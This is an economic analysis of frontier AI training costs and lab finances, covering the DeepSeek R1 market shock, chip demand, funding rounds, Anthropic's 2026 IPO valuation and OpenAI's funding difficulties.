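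Larger runs could explain the change, but so could better data or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training operations, which would help to separate these explanations. The change might also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text, but he still thinks the improvement is real.

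GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, but customers received it poorly and OpenAI's revenue stayed flat that autumn. No public evidence connects its reception to the size of its training run or to its running cost, so it should not be grouped with GPT-4.5. It still shows that a large improvement in pre-training can fail to increase revenue.

### Run size, total R&D and revenue

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Epoch AI's middle values for GPT-4.5 imply about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations at 25% utilization. So most of the new Claude models probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about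 seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which could matter commercially. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic doesn't publish sales by model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its growth came from the smaller runs.

At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million. Ten such runs would cost $2.2 billion, about 12% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all the rest went to serving customers and research outside those runs.

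Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. But labs need compute to find better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on both:

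**speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45**

In this model, quadrupling R&D compute without adding labour makes progress about 87% faster, even if the final training runs get no larger. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main result doesn't depend on this exact equation. METR, which evaluates AI models, had credited AI with 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Allowing for the growth in R&D compute brings that share below half.

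OpenAI's revenue also seems to follow its total R&D spending more closely than the size of its training runs. Between 2024 and 2025, its R&D spending rose about 2.5-fold and its revenue about 3.5-fold, while GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. But some of the influence is from revenue to R&D. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. A lab whose sales rise for any reason can afford more research, so the two would rise together even if research contributed little to sales.

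A single failed run is a fairly small loss for a lab of OpenAI's size. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $374 million and earned nothing, the loss was about 5% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D spending. At the top of Epoch AI's cost range, $1.2 billion, it would be about 15%.

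## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

In late December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, less than a sixtieth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. The model did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests, and anyone could download its weights.

Investors paid little attention until DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

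By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, Construction Dive reported. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. Oklo and NuScale, which develop small nuclear reactors, fell more than 20%, because investors had expected data centres to need a lot of new electricity.

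### What the $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours for V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
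| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The last row comes from a later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper, so investors didn't have it in January. The V3 report stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

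DeepSeek's reported chip-hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million from the model's size and the amount of training data, though outsiders can't verify how much data DeepSeek used.

V3 was cheap even compared with other final runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Comparisons in dollars can exaggerate the difference. Taboga cites a Stanford estimate of $170 million for the Llama run, 30 times V3's cost, but that assumes about $5.50 per chip-hour. At DeepSeek's rate of $2, the Llama run would have cost $62 million.

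The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending is in *DeepSeek Debates*, by Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for China. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

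The V3 run used 2,048 chips for just under two months, about 4% of the estimated fleet of 50,000. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $876 million, about 150 times the combined cost of the V3 and R1 runs. DeepSeek's research budget was probably smaller, since High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading and the weaker ones should rent for less. Even so, final runs were probably a much smaller part of DeepSeek's spending than headlines about the $5.576 million figure implied.

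### Which companies gained and lost

Investors drew three conclusions from DeepSeek: that frontier models would need much less spending, that rivals could copy a leading model quickly and cheaply, and that demand for chips would fall. Each could be true without the others. If rivals can copy OpenAI's models, for instance, OpenAI suffers, but Nvidia may not, because the rivals need chips too.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured US companies' abnormal returns from January 21 to 28, meaning the part of each share's return that movements in the wider market don't explain. AI developers and hardware companies averaged −4.6%. Among other companies, those that had discussed generative AI with investors in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. Across 733 companies, that gain was worth about $200 billion, or a third of Nvidia's loss. Investors seem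 to have expected cheap AI to move profit from its suppliers to its users.

Zhao's supplier group combines Nvidia with companies as different as Apple and Tesla, so the group's returns can't distinguish fear of cheaper rivals from fear of lower chip demand. Taboga reports returns for individual companies and compares them with returns in the days around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

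| | January 24–27, 2025 (R1) | July 15–17, 2026 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US-listed chip companies (SOX index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell sharply while those of Amazon and Meta, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, rose slightly, which fits a belief among investors that AI companies would need fewer chips. Moonshot didn't claim that Kimi K3 was unusually cheap to train, and the largest share price falls after its release were at Chinese labs that competed with Moonshot directly. These returns aren't adjusted for other news, which in July 2026 included renewed fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.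 OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed in 2025, so there is no direct measure of how R1 changed investors' view of them.

### Cheaper training and total spending

Amodei replied within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had an interest in the matter because he competed with DeepSeek and advocated tighter limits on chip sales to China. He accepted the figure of about $6 million for V3 but objected to comparing it with the billions that US labs spend in total. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that the training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier.

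Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the leading US models, a gap equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as a US model from a year before. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's costs were roughly on trend, though no Chinese company had previously been the first to show the expected saving.

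A lab that halves its training costs can train the same model for half the money or a better model for the same money. Amodei expected labs to choose the better model, because more capable models are worth much more. His reasoning depends on customers paying for the improvement, which they largely didn't do for GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadrupled in 2025, and OpenAI planned to triple its own in 2026. Investors who expected DeepSeek's methods to shrink frontier budgets were wrong, although a given level of ability did keep getting cheaper, as they had expected.

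Amodei's forecast was less accurate about where the money would go. He wrote that labs would soon use DeepSeek's innovations to train "multi-billion dollar models". The final training runs for most of the Claude models released in 2026 cost far less than that, and much of the growth in spending went to experiments and serving customers instead.

### How quickly rivals could copy a lead

R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and the extra training on top of V3 cost under $300,000. Amodei thought o1 was this easy to copy only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Labs were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. He expected few companies to keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. Patel and colleagues also expected the gap to widen.

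The gap hasn't clearly widened, since the best open-weight models were still only a few months behind on public tests in 2026. The conclusion about copying has held up best of the three.

Copying the leading AI models may have been cheap partly because their developers had already paid to train them. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*). A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga notes that the accusations remain contested. If they are true, a leader that stopped training new models or found a way to block the copying would raise its followers' costs.

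Taboga also explains why distillation may work less well for long tasks. If a model has a probability ε of straying from its teacher's example at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is:

**1 − (1 − ε)^T**

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A model trained only to imitate successful work hasn't practised recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but a developer following the leader has to pay for this training itself.

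OpenAI responded quickly to R1. It released o3-mini on January 31, and Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February that OpenAI had already cut prices twice. In August it released open-weight models of its own. But it also launched GPT-4.5 at a very high price a month after Nvidia's fall, despite having a cheap rival.

Premium prices did not fall to DeepSeek's level later either. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 cost a third more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in January 2025, though Opus is a higher tier in Anthropic's range. Followers also raised their prices as their models improved. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Sonnet had. K3 used a lot of tokens per answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 35% less than on Claude Opus 4.8.

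DeepSeek's low price had drawbacks for customers. SemiAnalysis later found that DeepSeek served many users at once on each chip, which lowered its costs but made answers slow. It also limited how much text the model could consider at a time, while other companies running DeepSeek's models offered more than 2.5 times that limit at the same price. Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of selling at cost to win customers, but the fact that independent hosts offered more for the same price suggests that R1 was cheap to run.

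Some customers did switch. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Yet companies that matched a leader's test scores have not come close to matching its sales. Moonshot reportedly had about $300 million of annual recurring revenue in June 2026, while Anthropic took in nearly 40 times as much in that quarter alone.

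### Chip demand and the Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many more uses for cheaper power. Many people applied his argument to AI after Nvidia's share price fell. They said that if DeepSeek's methods made AI cheaper, people would use so much more of it that total demand for chips would rise.

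This happens only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper, customers must buy more than ten times as many for total spending to increase. When each 1% price cut raises use by e%, and the new price is a fraction f of the old one:

**new spending ÷ old spending = f^(1 − e)**

Spending rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand, e, is above 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated that e was slightly above 1 for language models in the short run, which only weakly supports the Jevons argument. If e is 1.1, a tenfold price cut raises use 12.6-fold but spending by only 26%, and if e is 0.9, spending falls by about a fifth.

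The condition for chips is different from the condition for spending on tokens:

**growth in chips needed = growth in tokens used ÷ growth in tokens produced per chip**

When a lab cuts its price by accepting a smaller margin, each chip produces as many tokens as before, so any increase in use requires more chips. A price war could therefore reduce the labs' revenue while increasing Nvidia's.

Taboga estimates that token use on OpenRouter rose 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion a week in July 2026. If chips had become ten times more productive each year, a generous assumption, output per chip would have risen 32-fold, and those customers would still have needed over three times as many chips. However, OpenRouter is a small marketplace, and some of its growth probably came from customers who had bought tokens elsewhere.

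Cheap tokens also make new kinds of work affordable. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents doing biology research processed about 75 billion tokens with DeepSeek's newer models for roughly $3,300. About 98% of those tokens were repeated text, for which DeepSeek charges much less. The same tokens would have cost $1.1 million at o1's January 2025 list price for input, before any discount for repetition.

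The largest chip buyers didn't cut their plans after R1. Within two weeks of Nvidia's fall, Amazon had budgeted $105 billion of capital spending for 2025, up 35%, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Alphabet planned $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion, and Meta $65 billion, up from $39.2 billion. TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025) put the total including Microsoft at $325 billion, which leaves about $80 billion for Microsoft. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce overall spending.

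Companies plan data centres well ahead, so budgets announced so soon after the shock show little about how they judged DeepSeek. Their later revisions are better evidence. The four companies' combined plans for 2025 rose to nearly $400 billion, according to Winkler, Rattner and Herrera in *Big Tech's $400 Billion AI Spending Spree Drives Valuations to New Highs*. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that by October 2026 they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year.

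Nvidia's shares had regained their earlier price by the summer of 2025. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later, so the prediction that chip demand would fall was wrong, at least through April 2026.

Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice", but falling prices weren't the only cause. Coding agents became much more useful over the same period, and labs expanded their research, both of which would have raised demand for chips even if prices hadn't fallen. Cloud companies also buy chips before they have customers for all of them, so part of Nvidia's revenue reflects AI sales that those companies expect but haven't yet made.

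## How revenue growth and valuations pay for the next run

Labs also spend ahead of their revenue, and fast revenue growth helps them raise the money to do so. When a lab's revenue grows, investors value the company more highly, so it can raise more cash by selling the same fraction of itself. It spends the cash on compute, which it hopes will produce a better model and more growth.

The invented lab's monthly sales rose from $0.4 billion in January to $1.5 billion in December. If investors value it at 20 times its annualized revenue, it is worth $96 billion in January and $360 billion in December. Selling 5% of the company would raise about $5 billion in January and $19 billion in December, enough to pay for two years of its R&D.

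You and Bye call this a "compute feedback loop". Its last step may be the weakest, because revenue can grow without a better model. Some growth comes from customers who are only now starting to use existing models, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. Fast growth after a training run therefore doesn't prove that the run caused it.

### What a funding round costs the owners

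In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). That valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company at $900 billion before the round.

**share sold = cash raised ÷ (valuation before the round + cash raised)**

The new investors got 6.7% of the company (65/965). Someone who had owned 10% of Anthropic now owned 9.3%, but the stake was still worth $90 billion. Dilution costs existing owners money only if the company sells its shares too cheaply or wastes what it raises.

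To raise the same $65 billion at earlier valuations, Anthropic would have had to sell far more of the company: 15% at its February valuation of $380 billion, 26% at its December 2025 valuation of $183 billion, and 51% at its early 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion.

Demand for the round was strong. The newsletter A Letter a Day reported that Anthropic had agreed terms to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, but it eventually raised more than $60 billion at the same valuation.

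The round raised $1.38 for each dollar of Anthropic's annualized revenue. In that quarter, Anthropic had 52 cents of each dollar of sales left after paying for compute. At that margin and May's level of sales, it would have needed more than two and a half years to make as much from customers, after compute costs, as it raised by selling 6.7% of the company.

### Valuations and annualized revenue

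Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in late 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a June PitchBook note by Rolfes (2026). The early 2025 valuation comes from AI Productivity, and the December 2025 valuation comes from Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026).

| Lab and date | Valuation ($ billion) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Valuation ÷ revenue |
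|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | 61.5 | about 1 | about 60 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 183 | 9 | 20 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | about 1,500 | about 68 | about 22 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 25–33 | 26–34 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |

Anthropic's November revenue figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The December 2025 multiple is too low because investors had agreed to the $183 billion valuation earlier in the year, when revenue was lower.

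Between February and November 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose almost fivefold and its valuation almost fourfold. Investors were paying slightly less for each dollar of revenue by November, so revenue growth accounts for the whole increase in valuation.

The two labs' November multiples are even closer than they look, because Anthropic counts the cloud marketplaces' cut as revenue and OpenAI doesn't. If the marketplaces took 20% on half of Anthropic's sales, its multiple under OpenAI's accounting would be about 25. Although OpenAI was losing far more money and its sales had stopped growing, it was asking investors to pay about as much per dollar of revenue as Anthropic had.

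Damodaran (2026), a New York University finance professor well known for valuing companies, argues in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that investors would price both companies on measures such as annualized revenue, without estimating the businesses' lifetime earnings. If he is right, a lab's ability to raise money changes with each new sales figure. At 25 times revenue, the $20 billion that OpenAI removed from its annualized revenue figure in the autumn corresponds to $500 billion of valuation.

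### The Anthropic IPO

Anthropic sold shares on the stock market for the first time in November 2026. This initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, NPR, 2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The $83 share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the company sold about 5.4% of itself.

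In late October, Tully reported that Wall Street expected Anthropic to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, that would have meant selling 5% of the company. Anthropic ended up selling a slightly larger share for $19 billion less. But its own target had already fallen by then. Its November 10 filing aimed for a valuation of at most $1.4 trillion, according to Phalippou (2026) in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, and the sale valued the company above that.

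Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first-day gain went to the investors who had bought at $83. If Anthropic had sold the same shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $14 billion more, which exceeds its compute bill for the third quarter.

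Founders often limit how many shares their company sells because they don't want to lose control. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on Damodaran's valuation. This gives them one less reason to limit share sales, though Damodaran criticized the arrangement for leaving public shareholders with no influence.

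### How much revenue a price assumes

Rolfes works backwards from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to the future sales it implies. He assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year, so after four years the company must be worth $965 billion × 1.12⁴, or about $1,518 billion.

Rolfes also assumes that from 2030 Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after all costs and investment, grows 3% a year forever. The value of such a stream is the next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, here 9%. Dividing the cash flow by the cash margin (free cash flow as a share of revenue) gives the revenue:

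**2030 revenue = price × (1 + r)⁴ × (r − g) ÷ ((1 + g) × m)**

Here r is the required return, g the long-run growth rate and m the cash margin. The formula gives a free cash flow of about $133 billion in 2030, near the top of Rolfes's range of $120 billion to $135 billion. He expects a company with gross margins of 40% to 50% to have cash margins of 30% to 35%, so he estimates revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

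The table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline with a 12% return, 3% long-run growth and a 32.5% cash margin. The last column starts from $50 billion of annualized revenue in mid-2026.

| Assumption | Revenue needed in 2030 ($ billion) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 408 | 69% |
| Cash margin of 20% | 663 | 91% |
| Cash margin of 40% | 332 | 60% |
| Required return of 10% | 295 | 56% |
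| Required return of 15% | 605 | 87% |
| Long-run growth of 2% | 458 | 74% |
| Long-run growth of 5% | 311 | 58% |

Revenue growth before 2030 and the cash margin can make up for each other only up to a point. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, it would reach $800 billion, and a cash margin of 17% could justify a valuation of $965 billion. If revenue grew 40% a year, it would reach $192 billion, and the same valuation would require a cash margin of 69%, which almost no company could achieve.

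The IPO price of $1.5 trillion raises the baseline requirement to about $635 billion in 2030. Reaching that from November's $68 billion would take growth of about 75% a year.

Rolfes's margins look optimistic. His gross margin is the share of revenue left after all compute costs, including those for research. By that measure, Anthropic's gross margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, so it is still within his range. But turning a 45% gross margin into a 32.5% cash margin leaves only 12.5% of revenue for staff, marketing and tax, and US corporate tax of 21% would take most of that. If staff and marketing cost 15% of revenue, the cash margin would be about 24% and Anthropic would need about $560 billion in 2030. Paying staff in shares would save cash but dilute the investors.

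Even on those margins, Rolfes didn't think the price was low. In his base case, 2030 revenue is $250 billion to $350 billion, and he values Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion. If gross margins are below 35%, he values the company at $180 billion to $290 billion.

Damodaran reaches a much higher value by looking further ahead. He expects revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital (the return that investors and lenders require) of 9.74%. He also assumes that each $1 of investment adds $3 of revenue, which means investing roughly $310 billion over the decade. These inputs give a value of $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the IPO price. Revenue would have to grow about 31% a year for ten years, a much slower rate than in Rolfes's calculation.

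The longer the AI market takes to mature, the more revenue it needs to justify a given price, because investors expect a return for every year they wait. In August, Damodaran's slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* estimated the revenue needed to justify a price of $2 trillion, assuming a 30% margin after tax and a 10% cost of capital. The estimate was about $1.2 trillion if the market matures in ten years and about $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

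Other calculations can be tested sooner. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) calculates a valuation by multiplying revenue in 2028 by a profit margin and by the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. With an invented margin of 25% and an invented price of $25 per dollar of profit, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires $240 billion of revenue, about 3.5 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2026.

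capefearadvisors finds that a lot depends on 2027 alone. The newsletter assumes that, after next year, Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade from a similar size. At a price of $2 trillion, investors earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year if next year's revenue is $82 billion, and 11.4% to 13.9% if it is $193 billion. US government bonds pay about 5%. Buying at $1.5 trillion instead would add about 3 percentage points to each of those returns.

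Analysts disagree widely about what Anthropic is worth. The research firm New Constructs thinks it may be worth $144 billion, a tenth of Damodaran's figure (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Damodaran's own scenarios for 2036 revenue run from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Phalippou argues that nobody can forecast a company this new, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. That is a good objection to any single estimate of Anthropic's worth, but a weaker one to the backward calculation, which only shows what has to happen for a buyer to earn a given return.

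### When growth stalls

When a lab's sales stop growing, it has less revenue than it would have had, and investors tend to pay less for each dollar of it. Suppose a lab needs $40 billion of outside money and expects annualized revenue of $62 billion. At a multiple of 25, it would be worth $1.55 trillion before the investment and would have to sell 2.5% of itself. If revenue instead stays at $50 billion and the multiple falls to 15, the lab would be worth $750 billion and would have to sell 5.1% to raise the same amount. It would also need more than $40 billion, because the missing sales would have brought in some gross profit.

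OpenAI ran into trouble of this kind in late 2026. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting. It then postponed its IPO and sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By late October it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round as a bridge to an IPO.

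The first $11 billion arrived in early November, from investors including the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI expected the total to reach as much as $20 billion within weeks. At the start of December it was still struggling to close the round, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*.

The stall in revenue can't have caused the first cut, because OpenAI lowered its target in October, before anyone could know that sales would stay flat through November. Better explanations are a fall in AI companies' share prices and the correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue. The correction lowered the figure from $70 billion to $50 billion, which raised a valuation of $1.4 trillion from 20 times revenue to 28 times.

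The stall was probably one of several problems that made the smaller round harder to finish. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors also complained about OpenAI's opaque accounts and how fast it was spending cash. Anthropic's IPO gave them an alternative that they could sell on any trading day. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*. An adviser to wealthy people, a group OpenAI hoped to attract, said none of their clients were interested.

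Raising $30 billion at March's valuation would have given new investors only 3.4% of OpenAI, so dilution was not the obstacle. But a lower price would have reduced the value of employees' shares and shown publicly that investors had lost confidence. OpenAI has so far accepted less money at a price well above March's.

None of this has visibly reduced OpenAI's training yet. A $20 billion round would cover less than six months of adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate. But the $122 billion from March is much larger than OpenAI's losses in the following two quarters, so if the company has received all of it, it can keep spending for some time. An OpenAI spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's advertising business was growing quickly (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). If sales recover before the cash runs low,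 the missed target may never affect a training run.

### Whether spending follows revenue or leads it

Anthropic's compute spending was well ahead of its sales in 2024 but fell behind them in early 2026, and the company then had to rent expensive short-term capacity. Damodaran lists a shortage of compute among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. A lab that had bought compute well ahead of demand would have avoided the shortage.

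Anthropic's cash also suggests that its recent spending followed sales. According to Tully, the October prospectus showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year. Rolfes was therefore wrong to write in June that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of investors' money. Mowshowitz's estimates of what Anthropic has raised and what it still holds imply that it has used a net total of only about $10 billion of outside money since its founding. Investors paid for its early models, but the company had not yet needed the large 2026 rounds to pay for training.

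They did make Anthropic a more credible customer. It has signed compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and suppliers need to believe that it can pay. Damodaran notes that its credit rating is BB+, one step below investment grade, and that it can cite its access to the stock market as reassurance. Anthropic's spending commitments are again ahead of its revenue.

By either measure, OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is larger than the revenue it is on course to earn.

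Compute and revenue would rise together whether revenue drives compute or compute drives revenue. Dated figures for R&D compute alone would help show which drives the other, since inference spending follows sales almost automatically. The dates of compute contracts would also help, because a lab that receives chips this year may have ordered them based on a forecast from two years ago.

The best evidence would come from changes that affect only one source of money. AI shares fell in autumn 2026 for reasons partly unrelated to OpenAI's sales, and the fall reduced what investors would pay. If OpenAI cuts its R&D compute in 2027 while its revenue holds steady, outside money probably determined its budget. If a lab gains customers because a rival releases a bad model, and then spends more on research without raising new money, revenue was probably limiting its research spending.

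### Google and Meta

Google and Meta rely much less on this loop because they pay for training mainly with advertising profits. Meta, the clearer case, gave away its Llama models and never released Behemoth, yet it responded to Behemoth's disappointing results by setting up a new superintelligence lab. An independent lab with no model revenue and a failed flagship model would have had to persuade investors to fund another attempt. Meta's shareholders had little say because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes.

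Advertising profits no longer cover everything Google and Meta want to build. In June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, more than Anthropic had just raised, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. But Google's investors have a claim on its search business as well as Gemini, so a disappointing Gemini model would do much less harm to Google's fundraising than GPT-6.2 may have done to OpenAI's. If investors lose interest in AI for a year or two, Google and Meta can keep training on advertising money, while labs without a large cash reserve have to cut back.

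## Training as a bet on transformative returns

Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic assumes about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036. That is far above current sales but only about 2% of what the world's workers earn today, which is roughly $50 trillion a year according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). If transformative AI could do most of that work, its owners might earn much more than Damodaran assumes.

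People who expect transformative AI think training budgets shouldn't be judged by current revenue, because most of the return would come from a product that doesn't exist yet. Sevilla and colleagues write that revenue from automating labour could far exceed development costs, even if margins are thin and models are short-lived. They add that some investors don't believe this will happen, or suspect that R&D costs would grow as fast as revenue.

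### The expected-value rule

A lab that wants the highest expected profit should pay for training if:

**Δp × s × V > C**

Here V is the present value of automating most work, to everyone combined. The lab keeps a share s of it as profit. C is the cost of the training, minus any ordinary gross profit it brings in. Δp is how much the spending raises the lab's chance of success. A lab with a 30% chance of success whether or not it spends has a Δp of zero, so it has no reason to spend.

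Suppose AI takes over about half of the world's paid work in ten years, and this is worth $26 trillion a year from then on. Investors who want a 10% annual return would value that income at $260 trillion when it starts and about $100 trillion today. A lab's share would be worth about $10 trillion today if it captured a tenth of the income. Raising the chance of that outcome by one percentage point would therefore be worth about $100 billion to the lab.

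| Change to the example | Spending it justifies |
|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
| Chance of success rises by 0.1 points | $10 billion |
| Lab keeps 1% of the value | $10 billion |
| Automation starts in 5 years | $161 billion |
| Automation starts in 20 years | $39 billion |
| Investors want a 15% return | $43 billion |
| Investors want a 20% return | $21 billion |

When the possible return is this large, a tiny increase in the chance of earning it can justify an ordinary loss. GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of repaying its development cost while it was OpenAI's leading product. If success would be worth $10 trillion to OpenAI, raising its chance of success by 0.03 percentage points would be enough to justify that loss. Nobody can measure a change that small, so this reasoning is hard to refute and of little help in setting a budget.

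Larger sums are harder to justify this way. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If that compute earned nothing from ordinary customers, it would have to raise Anthropic's chance at $10 trillion by about nine percentage points to break even.

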